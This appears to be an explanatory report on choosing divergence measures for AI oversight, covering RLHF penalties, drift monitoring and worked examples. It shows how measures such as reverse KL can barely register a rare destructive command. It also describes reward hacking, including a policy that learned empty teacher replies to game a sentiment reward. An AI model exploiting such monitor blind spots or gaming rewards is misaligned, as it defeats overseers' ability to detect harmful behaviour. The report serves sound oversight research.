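# Choosing a divergence measure for AI oversight: what each one penalizes, flags and misses

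## What a divergence is and where AI oversight uses one

A divergence is a number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. Statisticians use divergences to compare a model with data, and information theorists use them to calculate how many extra bits are needed to code messages using the wrong probabilities. People who oversee AI systems use them to measure how far a system has moved from a distribution of behaviour they trust. During training, a divergence can serve as a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. After training, it can help a monitor pick out unusual outputs or detect that a deployed system has changed.

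How large a change looks depends on which of the many divergences is used to measure it. If a model starts taking one new action, but only very rarely, it may look almost unchanged by one measure and extremely different by another.

### A language model as a distribution

In the textbook definition given in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a language model is a probability distribution over strings. The strings are usually made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model produces tokens one at a time, so *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) calculates the probability of a whole text by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it, then multiplying by the probability that the text ends there. If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the end marker has probability 0.8, the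 reply has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072.

The same prompt can therefore bring different replies. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why tests before release are not enough. Overseers also compare distributions rather than single answers for this reason, since two models may give the same harmless reply once and still differ a hundredfold in how often they would give a dangerous one.

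In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, such a system is called a policy. It takes a prompt and returns a response, with a certain probability for each response. The reference is the distribution of trusted behaviour that the overseer compares the policy with. It is usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, the stage where it learns from example answers. Developers also use later checkpoints, and *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model found so far. A divergence from the reference measures change, whether or not the change is harmful, so a policy that has become more honest than its reference has also diverged from it.

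### Eight measures

In the formulas below, P is the policy's distribution over outputs for a given prompt, Q is the reference's, and Σ sums over all possible outputs y. Logarithms are natural, so KL values are in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

Reverse KL, short for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) ).

It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over what the policy does, and it is large when the policy does things that the reference rarely does. Forward KL swaps the two distributions:

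KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) ln( Q(y) / P(y) ).

The average now runs over what the reference does, so the result is large when the policy has stopped doing some of it.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) brings in the midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

This is the average KL of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it never exceeds ln 2. Total variation (TV) is simpler:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

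Total variation distance is the share of probability that has moved. It is also the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, such as "all replies containing a threat".

The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ (P(y) − Q(y))² / Q(y).

It squares each change in probability and divides by the reference probability, which makes it very sensitive to acts that the reference almost never takes. More extreme still is the largest log ratio,

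D∞(P ‖ Q) = max ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

the logarithm of the greatest factor by which the policy has raised the probability of any output. Its formal name is the Rényi divergence of infinite order. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, survey the family to which it belongs, with one member for each order α:

Dα(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α).

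The Rényi divergence of order α approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. It never falls as α rises, so reverse KL is at most ln(1 + χ²), which is at most D∞, the largest log ratio. Capping the largest log ratio therefore also caps reverse KL, but a policy with a small reverse KL may still have made one rare act vastly more likely.

The last two measures need an extra ingredient. For the Wasserstein distance it is a cost c(y, z) for each pair of outputs:

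W(P, Q) = min over plans γ of Σ γ(y, z) c(y, z).

A plan γ lists how much probability to move from each output y to each output z to turn P into Q. Each plan has a total, found by multiplying each amount of probability by how far it moves and adding the results, and the distance between P and Q is the smallest total any plan can achieve. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives an example where one distribution has all its probability at 0 and the other has all of it at 10, so the distance is 10.

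Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(y, z), a score for how similar two outputs are:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z).

Here E is an average, y and y′ are independent outputs of the policy, and z and z′ are independent outputs of the reference. MMD is large when outputs resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the version for finite samples, which averages the same similarity scores over pairs of collected outputs.

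Definitions of the same divergence can differ by a factor of two. Van Erven and Harremoës define total variation without the ½, and note that the halved form is also common. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) writes the JS formula without the halves but reports a value, ln 2, that is correct only with them. Anyone who copies an alarm threshold from a paper should check which version the paper computed.

### Probability ratios and likeness between outputs

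Reverse KL, forward KL, JS, TV and chi-squared are all f-divergences. In the form that Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, use,

Df(P ‖ Q) = Σ Q(y) f( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The recipe is to take the ratio of the two probabilities for each output, pass it through f, and average the results under the reference. Choosing f = t ln t gives reverse KL, −ln t gives forward KL, ½|t − 1| gives total variation and (t − 1)² gives chi-squared. JS comes from ½( t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2) ). The largest log ratio takes a maximum instead of an average, so it is not an f-divergence, but it too depends on nothing except the ratios.

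Because an f-divergence uses only the probabilities of sentences and not their meanings, it can give a rewording and a change of meaning the same score. Suppose a customer-service model used to write "Your refund will arrive on Friday", and a third of that probability has moved to another sentence. The new sentence might be "You will get your refund on Friday" or "We have cancelled your refund". If the reference gave both new sentences the same probability, every f-divergence returns the same number in the two cases.

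Wasserstein distance and MMD belong to a different family, the integral probability metrics. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) defines each metric in the family by a class of test functions on outputs. The metric is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function in the class. For the Wasserstein distance, a function's values at two outputs can differ by no more than the distance between those outputs. For MMD, the kernel limits how much they can differ. In both cases similar outputs must get similar values, so moving probability between near-synonyms changes the metric little.

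Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial measure that belongs to both families. Its test functions only have to stay within fixed bounds, so they can take opposite extreme values on two sentences that differ by a comma. Total variation therefore ignores how similar sentences are.

Measures in the second family require the overseer to define how alike two outputs are. This lets the overseer specify which changes matter, but a poor definition can make an important change look small. For example, a cost based on spelling would rate "do transfer the money" and "do not transfer the money" as close, even though they are opposite instructions.

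### Asymmetry, ceilings and infinite values

A case from van Erven and Harremoës shows how much the direction of KL can matter. In it, a policy keeps only the reference's outputs in some set A and scales up their probabilities to sum to one. If the reference gave A a probability of one half, reverse KL is ln 2, or about 0.69, but forward KL is infinite because the reference still produces outputs that the policy never does. If a policy instead keeps all the old behaviour and adds an output to which the reference gave probability zero, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is finite. *ARMOR* accordingly uses reverse KL as its training penalty and also records forward KL to check whether the model still covers what the reference covers.

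| Measure | Same in both directions? | Upper limit | Infinite when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | No | None | The policy does something the reference never does |
| Forward KL | No | None | The policy never does something the reference does |
| JS | Yes | ln 2 | Never |
| Total variation | Yes | 1 | Never |
| Chi-squared | No | None | The policy does something the reference never does |
| Largest log ratio | No | None | The policy does something the reference never does |
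| Wasserstein | Yes, if the cost is | The greatest cost between two outputs | Only if costs have no limit |
| MMD | Yes | Set by the kernel | Never, with a bounded kernel |

An upper bound makes a divergence easy to read and to set thresholds on, but the divergence stops changing once it reaches that bound. *Wasserstein GAN* illustrates this with distributions on two parallel line segments separated by a gap θ. Since the segments share no points, KL is infinite in both directions, as *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) works out step by step. JS is ln 2 however wide the gap is, and the Wasserstein distance equals the gap. A monitor that uses JS therefore can't distinguish a system that has just lost its overlap with the reference from one that has moved much further away. Saturation is worse in training, because there is no gradient to show which direction would bring the system back toward the reference.

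What about the infinities? Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, handle them with an extra term in the definition: the probability that the policy gives to outputs the reference never produces, times a multiplier that depends on f. For reverse KL the multiplier is infinite, and for total variation it is ½. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues use a blunter convention, under which every f-divergence becomes infinite as soon as such an output exists. The table follows Go and colleagues.)

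Exact zeros are uncommon with language models, because the softmax function that turns their scores into probabilities gives every text a probability above zero. Zeros do occur when an overseer defines the trusted distribution by a rule, such as "no text with a curse word". Nonzero probabilities can still be tiny. For example, a reply of 500 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 3 × 10^-151.

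The important property of a measure is therefore how fast it grows as the reference probability approaches zero. If the reference probability of an act the policy takes falls a thousandfold, the log ratio in reverse KL rises by about 6.9, while the chi-squared term grows roughly a thousand times. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) regard even the slower growth as a defect, because it discourages a model from finding new lines of reasoning to which the reference assigned low probability. An overseer worried about a rare catastrophic act may want the measure to discourage unlikely behavior in this way.

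### The training penalty

The best-known use of a divergence in AI oversight is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. This training usually assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two scores. Developers then train the policy to produce responses that score well.

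The difficulty lies in that last step. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximizes its score alone may exploit its errors. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists what this looks like in practice: repeated text, sudden changes of language, a flood of special characters, or mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for leaving the reference. Training maximizes

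E r(x, y) − β KL(P ‖ Q),

averaged over prompts x and over the policy's own responses y, where r is the reward and β, the penalty coefficient, sets the weight of the divergence against it. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty. (He writes λ for the coefficient, and Wu and colleagues write 1/η.) In practice developers estimate it from the log-probabilities of the tokens that the policy generates.

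The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lambert derives:

P*(y) = Q(y) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training reweights the reference. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and one earns a reward higher by 1, then at β = 1 the policy comes to prefer it by about 2.7 to 1, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000 to 1. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward.

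Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B with and without the reverse KL penalty. The training problems had checkable answers, so the reward came from correctness and not from human raters. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark reached 0.61 without the penalty and 0.51 with it. But the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, fell to 0.35 without the penalty, while the penalized model scored 0.48, close to where it had started. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.21 without the penalty and 0.125 with it. In this one experiment on a small model, the penalty lowered MATH accuracy by 0.10 but protected abilities that the reward did not measure.

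Nothing in the objective requires reverse KL in particular. Wu and colleagues analyse the general version, in which any f-divergence takes its place.

### Odd outputs and drift

Once a model is in use, an overseer may want to judge a single output. A divergence compares two distributions, so for a single output the overseer can use the log ratio, ln( P(y)/Q(y) ), instead. Reverse KL is the average of this log ratio, and D∞ is its maximum. A monitor can flag outputs with a high log ratio. If it has access only to the reference model, it can flag outputs with a low Q(y), although long, ordinary replies also have a low Q(y).

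Drift monitoring covers the whole stream of inputs or outputs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a change-point problem, in which the goal is to detect a shift away from a baseline distribution as soon as possible while keeping false alarms under control. In a deployed language model, the shift can come from many sources, such as users' prompts, the model itself, the documents it retrieves, its tools, or its refusal rules.

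Practice lags behind this formulation. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, list detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring. Workshop participants asked how to establish a baseline and how to set "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. A monitor also has less information than a trainer, who holds both models and can look up the probability that each gives to any text. Someone watching a deployed system may have only a log of its outputs. MMD can be computed directly from such a log, given a similarity score, but KL needs probabilities or some way to estimate them.

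### Which KL is "reverse"?

Papers do not name the two KL directions consistently, so a reader can mistake a result for its opposite. Wu and colleagues call the function t ln t "reverse KL" and −ln t "forward KL", where t is a ratio with the policy's probability in the numerator. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) calls t ln t "KL" and −ln t "reverse KL". In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call the RLHF penalty, KL(P ‖ Q), "reverse KL", but later give the same name to −ln t, which in their set-up is KL with the policy second. They note in a footnote that their order of arguments differs from other literature. Li and colleagues put the reference first in their notation for reverse KL, but the sum they write out is KL(P ‖ Q), which has the policy first.

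Go and colleagues, and Lambert in part of his book, name the KL directions relative to a target, the ideal policy P* that already includes the reward. Their "reverse KL" puts the policy first, as the penalty does, but compares it with P* instead of the model that training started from.

In this report, reverse KL means KL(policy ‖ reference) and forward KL means KL(reference ‖ policy), even where a source uses the names differently. The safest way to tell which one an unfamiliar paper uses is to check the formula rather than the name. The distribution outside the logarithm weights each term in the sum. If that distribution is the policy's and the other is the reference, the measure is reverse KL.

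## Three behaviour changes measured seven ways

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about its files and can also issue commands on its servers. For one prompt, the reference answers with probability 0.60, gives the same answer in other words with probability 0.30, refuses with probability 0.099999, and issues a destructive command, such as deleting a folder, with probability 0.000001. Three policies each differ from this reference in one way.

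| Output | Reference | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.60 | 0.599001 | 0.699998 | 0.30 |
| Reworded answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.099999 | 0.099999 | 0.000001 | 0.099999 |
| Destructive command | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Change A makes the destructive command a thousand times as likely, taking the added probability from answers. Change B replaces nearly all refusals with answers. Change C swaps the two wordings.

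A model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output will produce about one a day if it receives a million queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At that volume, the reference in the example, with its probability of 0.000001, issues about one destructive command a day, and the policy after change A issues about a thousand. Harmful outputs that appear only after many tries are also common in real models. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with safety training. It complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

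Most overseers would worry about change A first, want to know whether the refusals lost in B were justified, and ignore C. The Wasserstein distance is calculated here using a distance of 0.1 between an answer and its rewording and 1 between any other two outputs. The seven measures rank the changes as follows.

| Measure | A: rare command | B: lost refusals | C: rewording | Largest for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
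| Reverse KL | 0.0059 | 0.108 | 0.208 | C |
| JS | 0.0003 | 0.037 | 0.051 | C |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.30 | C |
| Forward KL | 0.0010 | 1.06 | 0.208 | B |
| Wasserstein | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.03 | B |
| Chi-squared | 0.998 | 0.117 | 0.45 | A |
| Largest log ratio | 6.9 | 0.15 | 0.69 | A |

The rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Some definitions of the same measure differ by a factor of two, which does not affect those comparisons. For example, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses half the chi-squared as defined here, and *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) uses twice the JS.

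### Why the rewording comes first in reverse KL, JS and total variation

Total variation is the easiest to work out. For change C it is

½ ( |0.30 − 0.60| + |0.60 − 0.30| ) = 0.30.

Total variation (TV) depends only on how much probability has moved. Change C moves 30 percentage points, B moves 10 and A moves a tenth of a point. Polyanskiy and Wu explain TV through a guessing game in which someone sees a single reply and must decide whether it came from the policy or the reference. The two error rates of the best possible rule add up to 1 − TV, which is 0.70 for C and 0.999 for A. After change A, almost every reply is just as likely under the reference, so a single reply is nearly useless for telling the two apart.

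Reverse KL for change A has two terms, because outputs whose probability stays the same contribute nothing:

0.001 ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.599001 ln(0.599001/0.60) = 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059.

The log ratio for the command is 6.9, ten times the 0.69 for the rewording in change C. But reverse KL weights each log ratio by how often the policy produces that output, and the policy issues the command in one reply out of a thousand. In C, the outputs that changed make up 90% of the replies.

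Reverse KL is usually described, including in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), as a penalty for putting probability where the reference puts none. That description can mislead here because it makes reverse KL sound like the right measure for catching a new destructive act. Reverse KL is six times as large as forward KL for change A, but the usual training penalty would still be about 35 times as large for swapping two harmless wordings as for making the command a thousand times more likely.

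For JS, the first step is to find the midpoint between the policy and the reference. In change C the midpoint gives each wording a probability of 0.45, and the policy's KL from it is

0.30 ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.45) = −0.122 + 0.173 = 0.051.

The reference's KL from the midpoint is the same by symmetry, so the average is also 0.051. In change A, the midpoint includes half of the policy's probability for the command, so the policy's probability can be at most twice the midpoint's, however rare the command was in the reference. If the reference had issued the command once in a billion replies instead of once in a million, JS for a rise to 0.001 would still be about 0.0003.

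If an overseer counts both wordings as a single output, all seven measures give zero for change C. But someone has to decide in advance which replies mean the same thing.

### Why the lost refusals come first in forward KL and Wasserstein distance

Forward KL averages over what the reference does, so the refusals in change B count with their old probability of about 0.1:

0.60 ln(0.60/0.699998) + 0.099999 ln(0.099999/0.000001) = −0.092 + 1.151 = 1.06.

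Reverse KL weights the same refusals by their new probability of 0.000001, so their term is close to zero. Nearly all of the 0.108 comes from the answers that replaced them, which contribute 0.699998 ln(0.699998/0.60). In change A, by contrast, forward KL gives the destructive command a weight of 0.000001, and the total of 0.0010 comes from the slight fall in ordinary answers.

If refusals fall from 0.000001 to exactly zero, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL stays at 0.108, JS at 0.037 and total variation at 0.10. Before that point, each tenfold cut in refusals adds about 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 to forward KL. At a million queries a day, going from one refusal a day to one every ten days therefore adds more to forward KL than change C does. Few overseers would consider that difference important, so a forward KL alarm needs a minimum probability below which further drops don't count.

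Polyanskiy and Wu's general definition of an f-divergence explains these limits. Two numbers describe how the function f treats extreme changes. The first is f(0), which multiplies the reference probability of any act the policy has dropped. The second, f′(∞), is the multiplier that Go and colleagues apply to acts the reference never takes, and it equals the value that f(t)/t approaches as t grows. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, so one can always pick the version of f that is flat at t = 1. Every output then has its own cost, which is never negative:

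| Measure | Flat version of f | Cost per unit of lost probability, f(0) | Cost per unit of new probability, f′(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | t ln t − t + 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Forward KL | −ln t + t − 1 | Infinite | 1 |
| JS | ½( t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2) ) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 1 | Infinite |

In change B, the refusals can add at most 0.1 × 1 to reverse KL, and the growth in answers adds 0.008, which gives the 0.108 in the table of results. The amount a lost behaviour can add is limited by how common it used to be. If a policy completely stops issuing a warning that the reference gave once in a thousand replies, that adds only about 0.001.

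Wasserstein distance reaches the same ranking as forward KL for B by a different route. Its value for change C is the probability moved times the cost of a rewording:

0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03.

Polyanskiy and Wu note that total variation is a Wasserstein distance with a cost of 1 between any two different outputs. Changes A and B involve only pairs with a cost of 1, so each has the same value in both rows. Change C's Wasserstein distance is a tenth of its total variation because rewording has a low cost. If the overseer set that cost above one third, C would replace B in first place.

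The overseer can also raise the cost assigned to an act. Setting the cost between the destructive command and every other output to 1,000 gives 0.000999 × 1,000, or about 1, for change A, and leaves B at 0.10 and C at 0.03. A cost of about 30 puts A ahead of C, and about 100 puts it ahead of B. By setting these costs, the overseer specifies how many rewordings or lost refusals it considers as bad as one destructive command. This helps only with acts that someone anticipated and that the monitor can recognize.

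MMD, the other measure that accounts for similarity between outputs, penalizes the rewording more. With a similarity score of 1 for identical outputs, 0.9 for the two wordings and 0 for any other pair, MMD is 0.0014 for A, 0.141 for B and 0.134 for C. B and C almost tie because MMD is a square root. Counting the two wordings as 90% alike reduces the square of MMD tenfold, but reduces MMD only by a factor of about three.

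### Why the rare command comes first in chi-squared and the largest log ratio

For change A, chi-squared is

(0.001 − 0.000001)²/0.000001 + (0.599001 − 0.60)²/0.60 = 0.998 + 0.000002 = 0.998.

The change in probability is the same size in both terms, but the first term is 600,000 times larger because the reference gave the command so little probability. In change C, by comparison, the denominators are 0.60 and 0.30, and the sum is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45.

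*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains how chi-squared differs from reverse KL by writing both as averages over the policy's actions. When an action has become more likely, its KL penalty grows linearly with the log ratio, while its chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. The command's log ratio of 6.9 counts as 6.9 in reverse KL and as about e^6.9, or 1,000, in chi-squared. Multiplying by the policy's probability of 0.001 gives 0.0069 for reverse KL and 1 for chi-squared.

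Chi-squared is 1.1 times reverse KL in change B, 2.2 times in change C and about 170 times in change A.

The largest log ratio dispenses with averaging. For change A it is

ln(0.001/0.000001) = ln 1,000 = 6.9.

It would also be 6.9 if the command rose from one in a billion to one in a million. At a million queries a day, that is a rise from one command in about three years to one a day. This is far less serious than the rise in change A, but the measure can't distinguish the two. It also misses lost behaviour. In change B the largest increase is in answers, with a log ratio of only 0.15. Putting the reference first and the policy second would give 11.5 for B, because the maximum would then be at the refusals.

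The Rényi divergences, which van Erven and Harremoës index by an order α, lie between reverse KL and the largest log ratio. At order 1, which is reverse KL, change A ranks last. At order 2, which equals ln(1 + χ²), A scores 0.69, C scores 0.37 and B scores 0.11. Between these orders, A overtakes B at about 1.6 and C at about 1.85. An overseer who wants a measure more sensitive to rare acts than reverse KL, but less so than the largest log ratio, can choose an order in this range or above it.

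### Approximations for rare acts

Two short formulas give the cost of making any rare act more common. Suppose that the reference takes an act with probability q and that the policy takes it with probability α, where α is much larger than q but still small. The extra probability comes from an ordinary output that has probability s in the reference, with s much larger than α. Reverse KL then has two terms:

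α ln(α/q) + (s − α + q) ln( (s − α + q)/s ).

The fraction in the second logarithm is 1 − (α − q)/s. For small u, ln(1 − u) is approximately −u, so the second term is approximately −(α − q), or −α because q is so small. This gives

reverse KL ≈ α ln(α/q) − α.

For change A the formula gives 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059, as in the table. Since α is much larger than q, the first term makes up most of the result, so a rule of thumb is α ln(α/q), which is about 17% too high for change A. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches the same rule with a policy that copies the reference most of the time and takes one chosen act in the remaining fraction α.

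The chi-squared calculation is simpler:

(α − q)²/q + (α − q)²/s ≈ α²/q.

The second fraction can be dropped because s is much larger than q, and q can be ignored in the first because it is much smaller than α. For change A, this approximation gives 1, while the exact value is 0.998.

The same reasoning gives about α for forward KL and total variation and about 0.35α for JS. None of these three depends on q, so their values are about the same whether the act was uncommon or almost unheard of. If the command had started at one in a billion and risen to 0.001, reverse KL would be 0.0128, a little over twice its value for change A, and chi-squared would be about 1,000.

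In reverse KL, the destructive command outweighs change C, the harmless swap of wordings, only once its probability reaches about 0.023, or 23,000 commands a day at a million queries a day. Chi-squared is more sensitive, but its threshold is still about 0.00067, or 670 commands a day. An overseer who cares about one particular act should therefore count that act separately and not rely on a divergence over all outputs.

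For entire responses, q can be far smaller than one in a million. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of −1339.70 under the language model Llama 2-chat. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat would have a reverse KL of

0.01 × ( ln 0.01 + 1339.70 ) = 13.35 nats.

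The chi-squared rule gives 0.01² × e^1339.70 for the same policy, a number with more than 570 digits. Reverse KL is still usable at this scale, but an overseer who applies chi-squared to whole responses has to cap the ratios or work with logarithms.

### Where the measures agree

The seven measures disagree this much because A and B involve extreme probability ratios. When two distributions are close, most f-divergences are nearly proportional to chi-squared, as Polyanskiy and Wu explain. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) shows that if the probability ratios stay within known limits, an f-divergence lies between two multiples of chi-squared. For very small changes, the multiple is half the second derivative of f at t = 1, which is ½ for both directions of KL and ⅛ for JS.

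The approximation works well in change C, where no probability changes by more than a factor of two. Half of chi-squared is 0.225, against 0.208 for both KLs, and an eighth of chi-squared is 0.056, against 0.051 for JS. The values are closer still in a smaller version of C that moves only three percentage points from answers to rewordings, with reverse KL at 0.00222, forward KL at 0.00218 and half of chi-squared at 0.00225. The approximation fails in change A, where half of chi-squared is 0.499 but reverse KL is 0.0059 and forward KL is 0.0010.

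Total variation is an exception, because its f has a corner at t = 1 and so has no second derivative there. Shrinking change C to a tenth of its size cuts total variation from 0.30 to 0.03, but cuts the KLs, JS and chi-squared by a factor of about 100. Many small shifts in wording therefore add up to more in total variation than in the other f-divergences. If a policy has changed only the balance among common outputs, reverse KL, forward KL, JS and chi-squared differ mostly in scale, and a developer can compensate by adjusting the penalty coefficient β. But no single value of β can make reverse KL treat changes A and C the way chi-squared does, because A is larger than C under one measure and smaller under the other.

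## Choosing the reference, the prompts and the unit of comparison

The ranking of changes A, B and C was based on the assumptions that the company trusts its reference, that only one prompt matters, and that whole replies are the right thing to compare. An overseer has to choose the reference, the prompts and the unit of comparison before picking a measure, because a poor choice can hide a change that the measure would otherwise show.

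### A reference that imitates people

A language model starts out as an imitator that predicts text people wrote. Developers who use such a model as the reference trust it to behave like those people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people.

Part of the reason is that KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour through a third point. The proof takes two lines. Suppose that trusted people never delete a folder, that the imitator deletes one with probability 0.005, and that the policy copies the imitator exactly. Then

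KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0 and KL(people ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.995 = 0.005,

but KL(policy ‖ people) = ∞.

Imitation training makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the training penalty makes KL(policy ‖ imitator) small. Neither limits KL(policy ‖ people), which is infinite if the policy sometimes does what the people never do.

The paper's main theorem is about situations that are new to the imitator. The imitator can't predict with certainty what the people would do in them, so it must assign some probability to acts they would never choose, and reinforcement learning can favor whichever of those acts earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues proved this for an ideal imitator that gives every computable hypothesis about the people a prior weight of 2^−n, where n is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits.

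The proof takes any hypothesis that has predicted the people well so far and adds the clause "once event E happens, pursue the reward" to its program. If E has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well, so the altered hypothesis keeps its weight relative to the original. The clause adds Δ bits to the program, enough to describe the event, the reward and how much reward to aim for. At least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on hypotheses that predict a switch to pursuing the reward after E. A policy that makes this switch has a reverse KL from the imitator of at most Δ bits, however long it then runs and however good the people were.

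More training data barely lowers the risk, because it helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem describes an idealized imitator that nobody can build, and it matters only if near-maximal reward is a bad outcome.

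The researchers therefore looked for the same effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. A policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a classifier. The base model also served as the reference, and the policy had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of reverse KL for the whole 256-token conversation. (A constant penalty had failed: the reward swamped it once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, and a larger penalty prevented learning.)

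With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. An empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5, and silence left room for more replies. The policy used most of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model also gave further silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the policy moved toward the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

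With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does in only one of about 22,000 (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps ignoring a student, so they infer that the policy was further from the human data than from the imitator. That inference relies on their judgement of what is plausible, and the experiment had three runs at each budget. Still, the policy exploited behaviour that the reference had not ruled out.

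The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the people act, and gives each act the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives answering a probability of 0.70, refusing 0.30 and deleting 0, and another gives them 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The imitator then gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0. These add up to 0.90, and with the remaining probability of 0.10 it asks a person for help. If the set contains the true description of the people, the imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the people do. KL from the imitator is then at least as large as KL from the people, so a cap on the first also caps the second, which is the quantity the overseer cares about.

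This imitator needs a person available to answer its requests. The requests become rare in the long run, since the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite. A harder problem is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible. Changing the measure does not remove the need for a better reference, and they find that total variation does worse than KL even when the reference is perfect.

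### Single actions or whole runs

An agent that acts over many steps poses another choice. The usual penalty works at the level of actions: at each state the policy reaches, it compares the policy's distribution over next actions with the reference's, and then averages over states. The alternative compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there:

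μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E Σ γ^t 1[state s and action a at step t].

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in simulations where the training reward was a flawed proxy for the true one. In one, a policy gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patients' health, but the proxy put more weight on the cost of the insulin. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs at the best penalty coefficient.

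| Simulation | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −43.4 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −2.65 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 8.54 |

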